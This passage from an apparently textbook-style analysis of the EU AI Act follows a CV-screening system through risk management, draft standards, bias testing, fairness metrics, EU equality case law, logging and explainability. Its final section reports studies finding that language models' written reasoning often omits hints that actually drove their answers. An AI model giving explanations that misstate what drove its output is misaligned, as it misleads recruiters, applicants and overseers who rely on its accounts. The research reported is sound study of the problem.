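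The cause was the misuse that the company had foreseen. A recruiter typed "no gaps in employment" as a requirement, and the exception for nurses put the dates back into the profiles. The second scoring did not help because it removes phrases but not dates. The company now blocks such requirements in the software. It could have done so from the start, so a market surveillance authority might conclude that the earlier warning never satisfied the order of measures in Article 9(5).

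### Risks outside the provider's reach

Article 9(3) limits risk management to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through development, design or adequate technical information. If an employer rejects every interviewee who has had a career break, the provider cannot prevent this by changing the parser. The employer is responsible for such risks under equality law, and some deployers must also address them in a separate fundamental rights impact assessment.

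Read literally, the limit would exclude a grave risk that nobody could reasonably reduce from Article 9, and so from the judgement of acceptability, while a small and fixable risk would count. A provider could then sell a system because its worst danger had no remedy. This can hardly be the purpose of an Act that aims at a high level of protection, and Article 9(5) requires the system's overall residual risk to be acceptable. The limit may also exclude few dangers in the system itself, because technical information counts as a way of reducing risk and a provider can usually warn deployers about a danger. No court has yet settled how the limit should be read.

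### The European standard in preparation

Article 9 does not explain how to choose a threshold such as the company's five points. At the Commission's request, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing a standard on risk management, EN 18228. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), builds on product safety principles. It requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. It makes management responsible for a policy on setting these criteria, and has separate procedures for individual risks and overall residual risk. A company that followed the draft would still have to choose its own threshold, but by a set procedure.

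Bisconti and Galisai explain that a general standard cannot set numerical thresholds because a rate of missed cases that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis. They propose general standards for methods and evidence, with profiles that set thresholds for each sector. A recruitment profile could fix the largest permissible gap for people with career breaks, so that individual companies would not decide it themselves.

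The draft's main addition is its vocabulary, some of which appears in *AI Risk Management*, a catalogue page from iTeh Standards. Under the draft, harm includes any "interference" with a fundamental right, even if the person suffers no loss and never finds out. An applicant whom the system rejected unfairly could therefore have been harmed even if she had already accepted another job. Vulnerable groups include people whose circumstances make them dependent on a system's decisions for their livelihood. These circumstances can be temporary, as with job loss, so many applicants with career breaks would qualify.

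The standard is not finished. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the drafters completed their text in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission. The formal enquiry, in which national standards bodies comment and vote, began in May 2026. The public in Germany could comment until 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). iTeh Standards lists 30 March 2027 as the publication date.

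Critics' comments on the draft of EN 18228 may not change the first edition. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced an exceptional measure for AI standards that lets the two bodies skip the final vote after a positive enquiry and leave comments to the next version. If they use it for EN 18228, they will finish the standard sooner, but critics will have to wait for the next version to have their comments considered.

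The Commission cited EN 18286, a related standard on quality management, in the EU's Official Journal in October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Until the Commission also cites EN 18228 there, following that standard gives a provider no legal presumption of compliance with Article 9.

### Who decides what is acceptable

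Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, argue that the Act confuses two different ideas. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The EU wants people to trust AI so that they will use it, and it regulates AI to make it trustworthy.
2. The Act relies on a conformity assessment before sale to ensure that high-risk systems are trustworthy.
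3. The standard behind this assessment is acceptability. The Act bans systems with unacceptable risks and admits high-risk systems whose residual risks are acceptable.
4. So the Act equates trustworthiness with acceptable risk.
5. Whether a risk is acceptable is a value judgement, and the Act leaves it mostly to developers, who have an economic interest in selling the system.
6. Trustworthiness also depends on how institutions control a system, communicate about it and answer for it over time.
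7. So a system can have "acceptable" risks and still not deserve people's trust.

They wrote about the 2021 proposal and about AI in public institutions, but much of their argument also applies to the final Act and to hiring. Recital 123 still presents the conformity assessment as the way to ensure "a high level of trustworthiness", and the wording on acceptable residual risk remains in Article 9(5).

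Step 4 overstates the role of acceptable risk, which is one condition among many. A system with almost no risk would still fail if it kept no logs or nobody could oversee it. Step 6 is also a weaker criticism now, because the provider must keep monitoring the system and repeat its judgement when new data arrive. But the CE marking still gives buyers a simple yes or no.

Step 5 is harder to answer because Article 9 uses the passive "is judged" and names no judge. In practice the provider decides, as the draft of EN 18228 states explicitly. The company behind the CV-screening system can also carry out its own conformity assessment, so an authority would normally examine its judgement only after the system was on sale. The company has reason to prefer a lenient threshold, which is cheaper to meet. Applicants with career breaks would want a strict one, but Article 9 does not require anyone to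 consult them.

The draft standard defines acceptable risk as the level accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society", but leaves each company to find out what those values are. A note describes consultation as useful for setting the criteria, and the draft lists charities and advocacy groups among those who can represent affected people. For the CV-screening system, an association of returning parents could tell the company more about the harm of repeated rejection than its engineers could.

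Standards bodies also make some of these value judgements. The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, has pointed out that CEN and CENELEC must make "broader discretionary choices" about safety and rights as well as technical choices. In November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness about this work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

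Defenders of the Act can reply that safety law has no other workable measure. Every way of hiring carries risks, including having a tired recruiter read 1,000 CVs. Without a level of tolerable risk, the law would have to ban all of them or permit all of them. Providers also need to be able to check that level before sale, when nobody yet knows how institutions will behave over the years. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* similarly defends risk as the basis for practical signs of trustworthiness, such as the CE marking, which remain subject to oversight by human regulators.

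This is a good answer to step 4, since some measure of risk is unavoidable, but it does not answer step 5, because the need for a threshold does not settle who should set it. The company could still use risk as its measure while consulting people with career breaks before setting its threshold, and publishing the result.

### Whether fundamental rights can be managed as risks

A deeper objection is that risk is the wrong measure for rights, whoever applies it. In *The EU AI Act*, the legal scholars Almada and Petit (2025) argue that the Act's mixture of product safety and fundamental rights can fail if it ignores the structural differences between the two legal traditions. One problem they examine is path dependence, the tendency of institutions to keep working as they always have. In an earlier version, they warned that the mixture might deliver too little of both safety and rights protection.

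IACL-AIDC Blog's *The EU AI Act* explains that product rules determine in advance what a manufacturer must do, and have mostly relied on easily measured quantities. The content of a right such as non-discrimination instead emerges afterwards, through arguments about particular cases. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* concludes that technical standards cannot certify compliance with fundamental rights, because whether a right has been violated depends too much on context and a court must decide it.

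Those who defend a proportionality reading reply that courts weigh rights too. Under Article 52(1) of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, the law may limit a right if the limit respects the essence of that right, serves a legitimate aim and goes no further than necessary. On this reading, a residual risk to a right is acceptable only if the resulting interference is proportionate. The draft of EN 18228 tends towards this reading. It separates absolute rights, which allow no interference, from qualified rights, which allow it under certain conditions, and part of an annex covers criteria for when an interference with a right is acceptable.

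On this reading, the prototype's penalty for career breaks was disproportionate, however few people it affected. The prototype had a legitimate aim, to find suitable applicants quickly, but the company could achieve this with a parser that removes dates, so the penalty was unnecessary. Article 9(5) also favours the less harmful design, because it requires providers to reduce risks by design as far as technically feasible.

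Risk management and rights law treat the remaining gap differently. If the revised system's true gap is two percentage points, then about 20 of every 1,000 qualified applicants with a career break miss a shortlist place they would otherwise have had. A risk manager would consider this a low rate, but under rights law each of the 20 may have a claim, and a low average does not defeat it.

Some forms of discrimination also cannot be balanced against other interests. Under EU equality law, treating a woman less favourably for a reason related to maternity leave is sex discrimination, and an employer cannot justify it by efficiency. If the system marks a woman down for a gap in her work history caused by maternity leave, the tolerable level of discrimination is arguably zero, but the company's threshold allows a difference of almost five points. The proportionality reading can accommodate this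 only by excluding cases where the law allows no balancing, and a provider needs a lawyer to identify those cases.

*Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) describes methods for managing risks to fundamental rights as relatively immature compared with those for health and safety. Engineers can use decades of accident records to estimate how often a machine injures its operator, but nobody has comparable records of qualified people whom software wrongly left off a shortlist.

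Almada and Petit are therefore right that the two traditions do not fit together neatly, but risk management can still help protect rights. It can uncover a harm such as the penalty for career breaks before anyone suffers it, which a court cannot do. The company's risk file can also serve as evidence in a later discrimination case, because it records which less harmful designs the company knew about and why it rejected them.

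## Data quality, bias and discrimination

The prototype's penalty for career breaks came from how its software handled CVs. A system can also be unfair because of the data used to develop it, which Article 10 of the AI Act governs.

The article covers training, validation and testing data. Developers use training data to fit the parameters a model learns, and validation data to tune the settings it does not learn, such as the score an applicant needs to reach the shortlist. They keep testing data separate for an independent evaluation before the system goes on sale.

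The amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10* page requires a provider's data practices to cover design choices, the origin of the data, and preparation such as labelling and cleaning. The provider must state its assumptions about what the data measure and assess whether it has enough suitable data. It must also examine the data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination, take measures against them, and identify any gaps in the data that prevent compliance.

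### From quality criteria to design choices

Article 10(3) sets four criteria for data sets. They must be relevant and "sufficiently" representative, and they must be complete and contain no errors, though only "to the best extent possible". The Commission's 2021 proposal lacked these qualifications, and hardly any large data set could have met its requirements. The provider judges quality against the system's intended purpose and can combine several data sets to meet the criteria. The company applies these criteria to the CV-screening system through the following choices.

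| Requirement | Design choice | In the CV-screening system |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance, 10(3) | Sampling plan | CVs from the occupations the company serves, not whichever CVs are easiest to get |
| Representativeness, 10(3) | Subgroup coverage | A minimum number of qualified CVs for each group the company compares |
| Freedom from errors, 10(3) | Label audit | Two recruiters independently judge the same CVs |
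| Completeness, 10(3) | Report on missing data | A count of the CVs and entries that the parser failed to read |
| Geographical and other setting, 10(4) | Local samples | CVs in the languages and formats of each country where the company sells |
| Origin of data, 10(2)(b) | Record of origin | The source of each CV and the purpose for which the applicant first supplied it |

Representative data need not contain each group in the same proportion as the population. Suppose that 2% of a company's applicants belong to an ethnic minority and that 36% of these minority applicants are qualified. The company needs about 370 CVs from qualified minority applicants to estimate a shortlisting rate of about 40% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. A random sample would need more than 51,000 CVs to include that many. The company therefore collects extra CVs from the minority and gives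 them less weight when it calculates the system's overall accuracy.

The label audit matters because "qualified" is a person's judgement. In the company's audit, two recruiters disagree about 6% of the men's CVs and 11% of the women's, mostly over how to count part-time work. The company writes a rule for part-time experience and has the CVs labelled again. Otherwise, every later comparison of qualified men and women would use inconsistent labels.

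Article 10 also singles out cases where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. If the company trained a later version on the people employers hired from its shortlists, the new version would learn little about good applicants the first version had rejected. The company therefore also has recruiters assess a random sample of rejected applicants.

### When the provider trains no model

The company bought its language model and has never seen most of the model's training data. Punzi and colleagues study this kind of recruitment system, in which the provider neither trains nor fine-tunes the model. They point out that such a provider may lack the information it needs to prove compliance.

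It is unclear how much of Article 10 applies to such a provider. Under Article 10(6), the quality criteria cover only testing data if a system is developed without "techniques involving the training of AI models". The company can argue that it trained nothing. An authority can reply that the system depends on a trained model and that the exception is meant for software such as hand-written rules. The second reading protects applicants better, but it would make the company responsible for data it cannot inspect.

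Testing data are covered under either reading, so building a careful test set is the company's safest step. For the rest, the company depends on the model's developer. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to provide documentation to companies that build on them, including information on the type and origin of the training data. The written agreement under Article 25(4) can also give the company technical access for bias tests.

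Bias can also enter without training. If the company puts five examples of "excellent" CVs into its instructions to the model and all five come from men, the examples may influence the scores. The Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's parameters, so these examples do not qualify. A test of the whole system would still detect their effect.

### Sensitive data for detecting bias

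Testing the system for bias against disabled people or an ethnic minority requires data that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits anyone from processing. These "special categories" include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. They don't include sex or age, so the company can test for bias by sex or age under the GDPR's ordinary rules.

The AI Act's original answer to this conflict between equality law and data protection law was Article 10(5), the subject of a legal analysis by van Bekkum (2024), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*. It let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amendment deleted that paragraph and put a wider permission into a new Article 4a. According to the wording on ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act Processing of special categories of personal data* page, a provider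 may use the data only exceptionally, where this is strictly necessary, and under six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The provider limits re-use of the data and protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
- Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents it.
- No other party receives or can access the data.
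- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- The provider's records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not do.

Article 4a(2) extends the permission, under the same conditions, to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The European Parliament and Council reasoned that deployers can also cause bias and that bias can arise outside high-risk systems. The paragraph does not require anyone to look for bias. The National Law Review reported that in January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities asked the legislature to keep the strict necessity test, define the scope clearly and require robust safeguards. The final text applies strict necessity to everyone who uses the permission.

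Article 4a's new place in the Act affects when it applies. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* page reproduces the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which puts Article 4a in Chapter I. That chapter already applies, whereas Article 10 is in Chapter III and does not apply until December 2027. The company can therefore use sensitive data now to prepare for a duty it does not yet have, as the legislature intended.

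The ban on access by other parties still prevents an employer that collects data on applicants' ethnic origin from simply sending them to the software company, which knows how to test the system. Since the amendment, the employer can run the test itself. The company could supply a module that runs on the employer's computers and reports only totals large enough to conceal individuals. Applicants may still decline to state their origin, and if those who fear discrimination decline more often, the totals will be misleading.

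### Fairness measures in the recruitment round

The employer in the running example has complete figures by sex for its 1,000 applicants. Researchers have proposed many statistical definitions of fairness, and the same shortlist satisfies some of them and fails others.

| Measure | Men | Women | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate: share of all applicants shortlisted | 120 of 600 (20%) | 60 of 400 (15%) | No |
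| True positive rate: share of qualified applicants shortlisted | 96 of 240 (40%) | 48 of 120 (40%) | Yes |
| Precision: share of the shortlisted who are qualified | 96 of 120 (80%) | 48 of 60 (80%) | Yes |
| False positive rate: share of unqualified applicants shortlisted | 24 of 360 (6.7%) | 12 of 280 (4.3%) | No |

Demographic parity fails because men and women are shortlisted at different rates. Equal opportunity holds because qualified men and women have the same chance of being shortlisted. Predictive parity also holds because the same share of shortlisted men and shortlisted women are qualified. Equalised odds fails because it requires equal false positive rates as well as equal true positive rates, and unqualified men are more likely than unqualified women to be shortlisted.

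The company cannot remove these conflicts by improving its code. Among the men, 40% are qualified, and among the women, 30%. In any group, two products must be equal, because both give the share of all applicants who are qualified and shortlisted:

selection rate × precision = share qualified × true positive rate

For men this is 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16, and for women 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12. If precision and the true positive rate are the same for both sexes, the ratio of women's to men's selection rates must equal the ratio of the proportions of women and men who are qualified, which here is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75.

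If the company raises the women's selection rate to 20% by shortlisting 80 women instead of 60, it cannot keep both precision and the share of qualified applicants shortlisted equal for women and men. If precision stays at 80%, the shortlist includes 64 of the 120 qualified women, or 53%, compared with 40% of the qualified men. If the shortlist still includes only 48 qualified women, precision for women falls to 60%.

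False positive rates create a similar conflict. Alexandra Chouldechova proved in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) that when groups differ in their share of positive cases, a system with equal precision across groups cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates, unless its predictions are perfect. Her example was software that predicts reoffending, but the result also applies to hiring.

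In the United States, a selection ratio of 0.75 would generally be treated as evidence of adverse impact under the four-fifths rule, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. The rule sets the threshold at 80% of the highest group's selection rate, and many software tools for testing bias have this threshold built in. The rule is not EU law, so a European employer gains no legal protection by reaching 0.80. The ratio also does not account for sample size. In this round, the gap of five percentage points is about two standard errors, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in roughly one round in 20.

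### Draft standards on data sets and bias

Article 10 does not specify which of these measures a provider must use, and the European standards meant to fill in the detail are unfinished. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, listed two relevant projects as under development in July. The first, prEN 18284, covers data sets. According to DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* project page, the draft defines metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, which closely match the criteria in Article 10(3).

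The other draft, prEN 18283, is about bias. According to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*, the Commission requested it to support the Act's rules on data governance. Napolitano (2026) reports in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* that it opened for public comment in October 2026. Its scope includes bias from algorithm design choices as well as from data, so it would cover a fault like the one in the prototype's parser. According to DIN's page on the draft, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the scope also includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". This wording is a weak starting point for equality law, under which a practice can be unlawful even if it does exactly what its makers specified.

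The drafters have found it difficult to choose measures of bias. In a June 2025 outline of the bias standard, the working group's convenor marked the part on these measures "help welcomed" (Davenport, in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*). Two existing European documents offer guidance on data governance and on treating unwanted bias, but *Standardised bias?* stresses that they are a technical report and a technical specification, not standards.

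Both drafts are on the fast track that can skip the final vote. According to the law firm CMS, critics say that a smaller drafting group and shorter steps weaken the principle of consensus. This criticism is especially strong for bias, because the choice between equal selection rates and equal true positive rates determines who gets interviews. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission must still check that a published standard accurately reflects the Act before citing it in the Official Journal.

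### What EU equality law would consider

A woman the system left off the shortlist would rely on Directive 2006/54/EC, which covers sex discrimination in employment. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of their sex. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice puts people of one sex at a particular disadvantage. The provision, criterion or practice is lawful only if a legitimate aim justifies it and the means are appropriate and necessary. Other directives contain similar rules on ethnic origin, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation.

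In *Kalliri* (2017), for example, the Court of Justice considered a Greek rule that police recruits of either sex had to be at least 1.70 metres tall. The rule disadvantaged far more women than men. The Court accepted that the police needed physically capable officers but doubted that a height limit was an appropriate and necessary way to find them.

The applicant would first have to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The selection rates of 20% and 15% could help her, but EU law sets no ratio at which the presumption arises. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met a two-year employment condition. The Court thought this difference did not appear considerable, but added that a smaller gap could count if it persisted over a long period. The way the employer's figures are presented also matters, because they look much closer together as rejection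 rates of 80% and 85%.

The court would also have to decide whom to compare. The employer would compare only qualified applicants and find no gap. The applicant could challenge the definition of "qualified". Suppose the vacancy required five years of full-time work, and 40 more women would have qualified if the employer had counted equivalent part-time experience. Then 160 of the 400 women would be qualified, or 40%, the same share as among the men. If none of those 40 was on the shortlist, the system found only 48 of the 160 qualified women, or 30%, and no longer satisfies equal opportunity as it did under the old definition.

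If the court presumes discrimination, the employer must prove there was none or justify the practice. *Bilka* (1986) requires the practice to serve a real business need and to be suitable and necessary for meeting it. The employer would need evidence that the score identifies people who can do the job and that no less harmful method would work as well.

An employer's secrecy can count against it in a discrimination case. In *Danfoss* (1989), the Court placed the burden of proof on an employer whose pay system was wholly opaque and whose female employees earned less on average. In *Meister* (2012), it held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else and on what criteria, but that a court may consider the employer's refusal to give any information. An employer that cannot explain how its software ranked applicants may therefore be in a worse position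 than one that can.

The company also cannot safely close the gap by giving women a lower pass mark. This would treat men less favourably because of their sex, which is direct discrimination unless it qualifies as positive action. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), the Court rejected a Swedish rule that preferred a sufficiently qualified candidate of the under-represented sex over a better-qualified candidate of the other sex. Changing the requirement on full-time work would be safer, because it removes an obstacle without treating applicants differently by sex.

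Authorities already apply equality law to algorithms without waiting for Article 10 or a standard on bias. Napolitano describes two decisions that found Facebook's delivery of job advertisements discriminatory, one by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights in February 2025 and the other by France's equality body in October 2025. Both followed an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness, which had revealed a large gap between the numbers of men and women who saw particular advertisements.

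### Whether fairness can be automated

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021) that no fixed metric can capture EU non-discrimination law. They reviewed the case law and found no consistent rule on which groups to compare, how large a disadvantage must be or what evidence proves it. Judges settle these points case by case and often rely on common sense instead of statistics. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell value this flexibility because it lets courts adapt the idea of equality to the circumstances. A developer who writes a single definition and threshold into software takes over a decision that belongs to judges and legislators.

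They still see a need for measurement. Automated discrimination is often too subtle for its victims to notice, so courts will need statistics more than before. They propose *conditional demographic disparity* as a common starting point for evidence. It compares a group's share of the rejected with its share of the successful, if necessary within categories that the law accepts as relevant. In the employer's round, women make up 41% of rejected applicants and 33% of the shortlist, so there is a disparity. Among qualified applicants they make up 33% of both, so the disparity disappears. A court would see both results and decide whether "qualified" is a legitimate category.

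*Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021), by the same three scholars, raises a further objection to measures such as equal opportunity. These measures treat past labels as correct, so a system can satisfy them perfectly and still reproduce the prejudices of the recruiters who labelled the data. EU equality law also aims to reduce existing inequality, so in their view a company that relies on such a measure should have to justify it. The label audit only partly answers this objection, because two recruiters can share a prejudice.

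In *Implications of the AI Act for Non-Discrimination Law and Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), Luca Deck and co-authors observe that equality law deals with individual cases after a system is in use, while technical work on fairness tries to reduce inequality during design. They argue that the AI Act could connect the two by moving some responsibility for preventing discrimination to the design stage. Developers would have to look for disparities and correct them early, but courts, not software, would still make the final decision about what is lawful.

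Kristof Meding is more cautious in *It's complicated* (2025). He finds the Act's rules on input data and on monitoring outputs often inconsistent, doubts that all of them are computationally feasible, and calls for more specific auditing and testing methods. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues work on such methods in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025). They break each legal requirement into *controls*, such as checks on documents and procedures, and *tests*, which measure the system's behaviour. For example, a record of origin is a control and a comparison of shortlisting rates is a test. They say their breakdown is not a definitive interpretation of the law and that other sectors may need a different one. Punzi and colleagues, working with a bank's developers and compliance staff, chose guiding questions to prompt critical reflection.

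These replies only partly answer the argument of Wachter and her co-authors. A test can alert the company to a disparity, but it cannot establish that a disparity is justified or that a system showing none is lawful. Article 9(8) still requires the company to set a measure and threshold before sale, but the company can avoid treating that threshold as proof of whether the system discriminates. In the employer's hiring round, a lawyer and someone who knows the job would review the unequal selection rates, even though two other measures show no gap. They would examine the requirement of full-time work, which no calculation based on the existing labels would have tested. Having a recruiter check the finished shortlist would be a poor substitute, since people often follow biased recommendations.

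## Transparency, documentation and explanation

The AI Act treats what people call "transparency" as four separate duties. In hiring, for example, a lawyer reviewing an employer's unequal selection rates needs records of how the system worked. A market surveillance authority investigating a company wants proof of compliance. A recruiter wants to know what a score of 61 means, and a rejected applicant wants to know why she failed.

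| Form of transparency | Who owes it to whom | What someone must build |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Articles 11 and 18, Annex IV) | Provider to authorities | A file that demonstrates compliance and stays available for ten years |
| Logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26(6)) | Provider and deployer keep them; authorities can ask for them | Automatic recording of events while the system runs |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Provider to deployer | Output that a recruiter can interpret, and a guide to accuracy and limits |
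| Explanation of a decision (Article 86) | Deployer to the affected person | A way to establish what part the system played in one decision |

The applicant is entitled only to the last of these. She may still be able to read the instructions, because Annex VIII requires providers of most Annex III systems to upload them to the public EU database, with a short description of the system's data and operating logic. Article 26(11) will require the employer to tell her that it uses a high-risk system, but does not expressly require the employer to name the product.

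### A file for the authorities

The provider must draw up the technical documentation before sale and keep it up to date. Annex IV, as it appears in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, requires the provider to record what the system optimises for, the key design choices and the reasons and assumptions behind them, and any trade-offs made to meet the requirements. The documentation must also include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible.

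For the CV-screening system, the file records why the parser removes employment dates and why the company made an exception for vacancies that depend on them. It also includes the five-point threshold for career breaks, dated to show that the company set it before the test. Because engineers cannot reliably reconstruct such reasons a year later, the company stores each design decision with the version of the code it affects. It releases no version without a signed test report.

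Ordinary software documentation falls well short of this. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) tests a tool that reads a system's documentation and works out its risk level under the Act. For an open-source program that ranks CVs, the tool could not determine 38 of the 44 facts it looks for from the public files. This was only one program, and a company's internal files may be fuller, but an authority could not assess a system from files like these.

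Small and medium-sized companies may present the documentation in a simplified form, which the Commission must provide. The 2026 amendment extended this option to somewhat larger firms, known as small mid-caps. Outside assessors must accept the form, according to the European Commission's *Article 11* page. The system itself must still meet the same requirements.

### One entry in the log

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let deployers monitor the system's operation. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, so the company has to choose which fields to log. aai-institute's engineering guide *Record keeping* recommends logging inputs, outputs, times, expected outputs and changes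 made by users. Punzi and colleagues suggest adding automatic alerts when a fairness measure crosses a set limit.

The following entry concerns a qualified applicant in the employer's round who had taken an 18-month career break.

| Field | Entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Event | CV scored, 14 March 2028, 10:42:07 UTC | Puts events in order |
| Case | Vacancy 118, applicant 0427 | Identifies the case without the applicant's name |
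| Versions | Software 2.3, parser 1.8, language model version, instruction text 14 | Shows what produced the score |
| Job requirements | Recruiter 07's text, including "no gaps in employment" | Reveals misuse |
| Input | Fingerprint of the CV file; employment dates kept | Shows what the model received |
| Output | Score 61, score needed 68, not shortlisted | Records the result |
| Second scoring | Score 62 without phrases about the break; no referral | Shows whether the control worked |
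| Human action | None; nobody opened the CV | Shows whether a person took part |

The fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from the file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The fields on job requirements and input let the company find out why the system shortlisted only 20% of qualified people with career breaks. From the scores alone, the company could have seen the gap but not its cause. Even this entry does not show why the model gave the applicant 61 points.

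Logs are weak evidence if someone can rewrite them unnoticed, so Buscemi and colleagues include tamper-evident logs among their checks. Such a log can store a hash of each entry in the next one, so that a later change to an entry creates a detectable mismatch.

Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. If the system runs on the company's servers, the company is mainly responsible for keeping the logs. Six months may be too short, because a discrimination case can take much longer. But the GDPR forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary, so the employer should choose a period based on the national time limit for such claims.

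CEN and CENELEC's planned standard EN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Like EN 18228, it gives no presumption of conformity yet, so the company has to justify its own choice of log fields.

### Instructions that state the limits

Under Article 13, the instructions for use must be "concise, complete, correct and clear". They must give the system's accuracy and the measures behind it, and describe foreseeable circumstances that could endanger fundamental rights. The company's instructions include this passage:

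> There are often more qualified applicants than places on the shortlist. In our tests, about four in five people on it were qualified, but it left out more than half of all qualified people, so a missing name does not mean that someone is unsuitable. The system shortlisted 41% of qualified people with a career break of a year or more, and 43% of those without one (2,000 CVs in each group). We had too few CVs from people who disclosed a disability to give a figure for that group. If a vacancy depends on recent practice, the system uses employment dates, and a break can lower a score sharply. For these vacancies, you should read the CVs of applicants with a break yourself.

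In the employer's round, the system left out 216 of the 360 qualified applicants. Even a perfect ranking would have left out 180, because the shortlist had only 180 places. Recruiters would not learn this from a general warning that "results may vary", but if they understand it, they can ask for a longer list.

According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions need to include performance figures for particular groups only "when appropriate". Annex IV requires similar figures in the technical documentation, so a provider could disclose a weakness to the authorities and leave it out of the instructions. For a hiring tool, leaving it out would be hard to defend, because the employer is liable under equality law for the differences in those figures.

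### Whether Article 13 requires an explainable model

Article 13(1) requires a system's operation to be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A large language model uses billions of parameters to score a CV, and nobody can follow the calculation. Lawyers and engineers disagree about whether such a model can meet the requirement.

Those who think the Act requires explainability can point to its wording. Article 13(1) applies to the system's design and operation, so a good manual cannot make up for an unintelligible system. Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to interpret the output correctly, and Annex IV requires an assessment of the technical measures that help them do so. Recital 7 also supports this reading because it refers to the 2019 Guidelines, which include explicability.

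A strict form of this reading would rule out opaque models for high-risk uses. Cynthia Rudin made a technical case for such a policy in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), although she was not writing about the Act. She argued that if a simpler explanation matched an opaque model in every case, it could replace the model, so any explanation that cannot replace it must sometimes be wrong. A milder form would allow opaque models if the provider adds techniques that explain their output. An engineering guide, aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, links such techniques to Article 13(1) and to the contents of the instructions.

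In *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act* (2023), Cecilia Panigutti and co-authors, several of whom worked for the European Commission, argue that the proposed Act neither required explanation techniques, which have technical limitations, nor banned black-box systems. In their view, it dealt with opacity through documentation, information for deployers and human oversight. Deployers would need information they could use, whether or not anyone could explain the model's internal workings.

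The final text and the legislative history both support Panigutti and her co-authors. The instructions must describe a system's capabilities to explain its output only "where applicable", a qualification that would make little sense if every system needed such capabilities. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed requiring providers to use all available technical means, in line with the state of the art, to make output interpretable. It also proposed requiring enough transparency for deployers to explain decisions to the people affected. The final Article 13 contains neither requirement.

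The Act therefore probably does not require any particular kind of model or explanation technique, although no court has ruled on this. It does require output that a recruiter can interpret, and a score of 61 alone would hardly qualify. At a minimum, the company should show the score needed for the shortlist, which job requirements the system treated as met, and the passages in the CV that support each finding. Whether recruiters use this information well is a separate question of human oversight.

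One design would largely satisfy both sides. The language model would only extract facts from the CV, such as months of relevant experience, and a published table would give points for each fact. A recruiter could check the facts against the CV and add up the points by hand. But a fixed table can undervalue an unusual career. The company in the example therefore lets the language model produce the score, and needs another way to explain it.

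### Whether explanations reflect what drove the output

The easiest way to explain a language model's output is to ask the model for its reasons. It will produce a fluent answer, but even a convincing explanation may not be *faithful*, which means it may not reflect what actually drove the output.

Miles Turpin and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They nudged models towards particular answers, for example by giving them sample questions whose correct answer was always option A, or by hinting at a wrong answer in the question. The hints lowered accuracy the most, by as much as 36%. The models' written reasoning supported the wrong answers but almost never mentioned the nudges.

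Newer models that reason at length before answering had the same problem. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints to the answer into their questions. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

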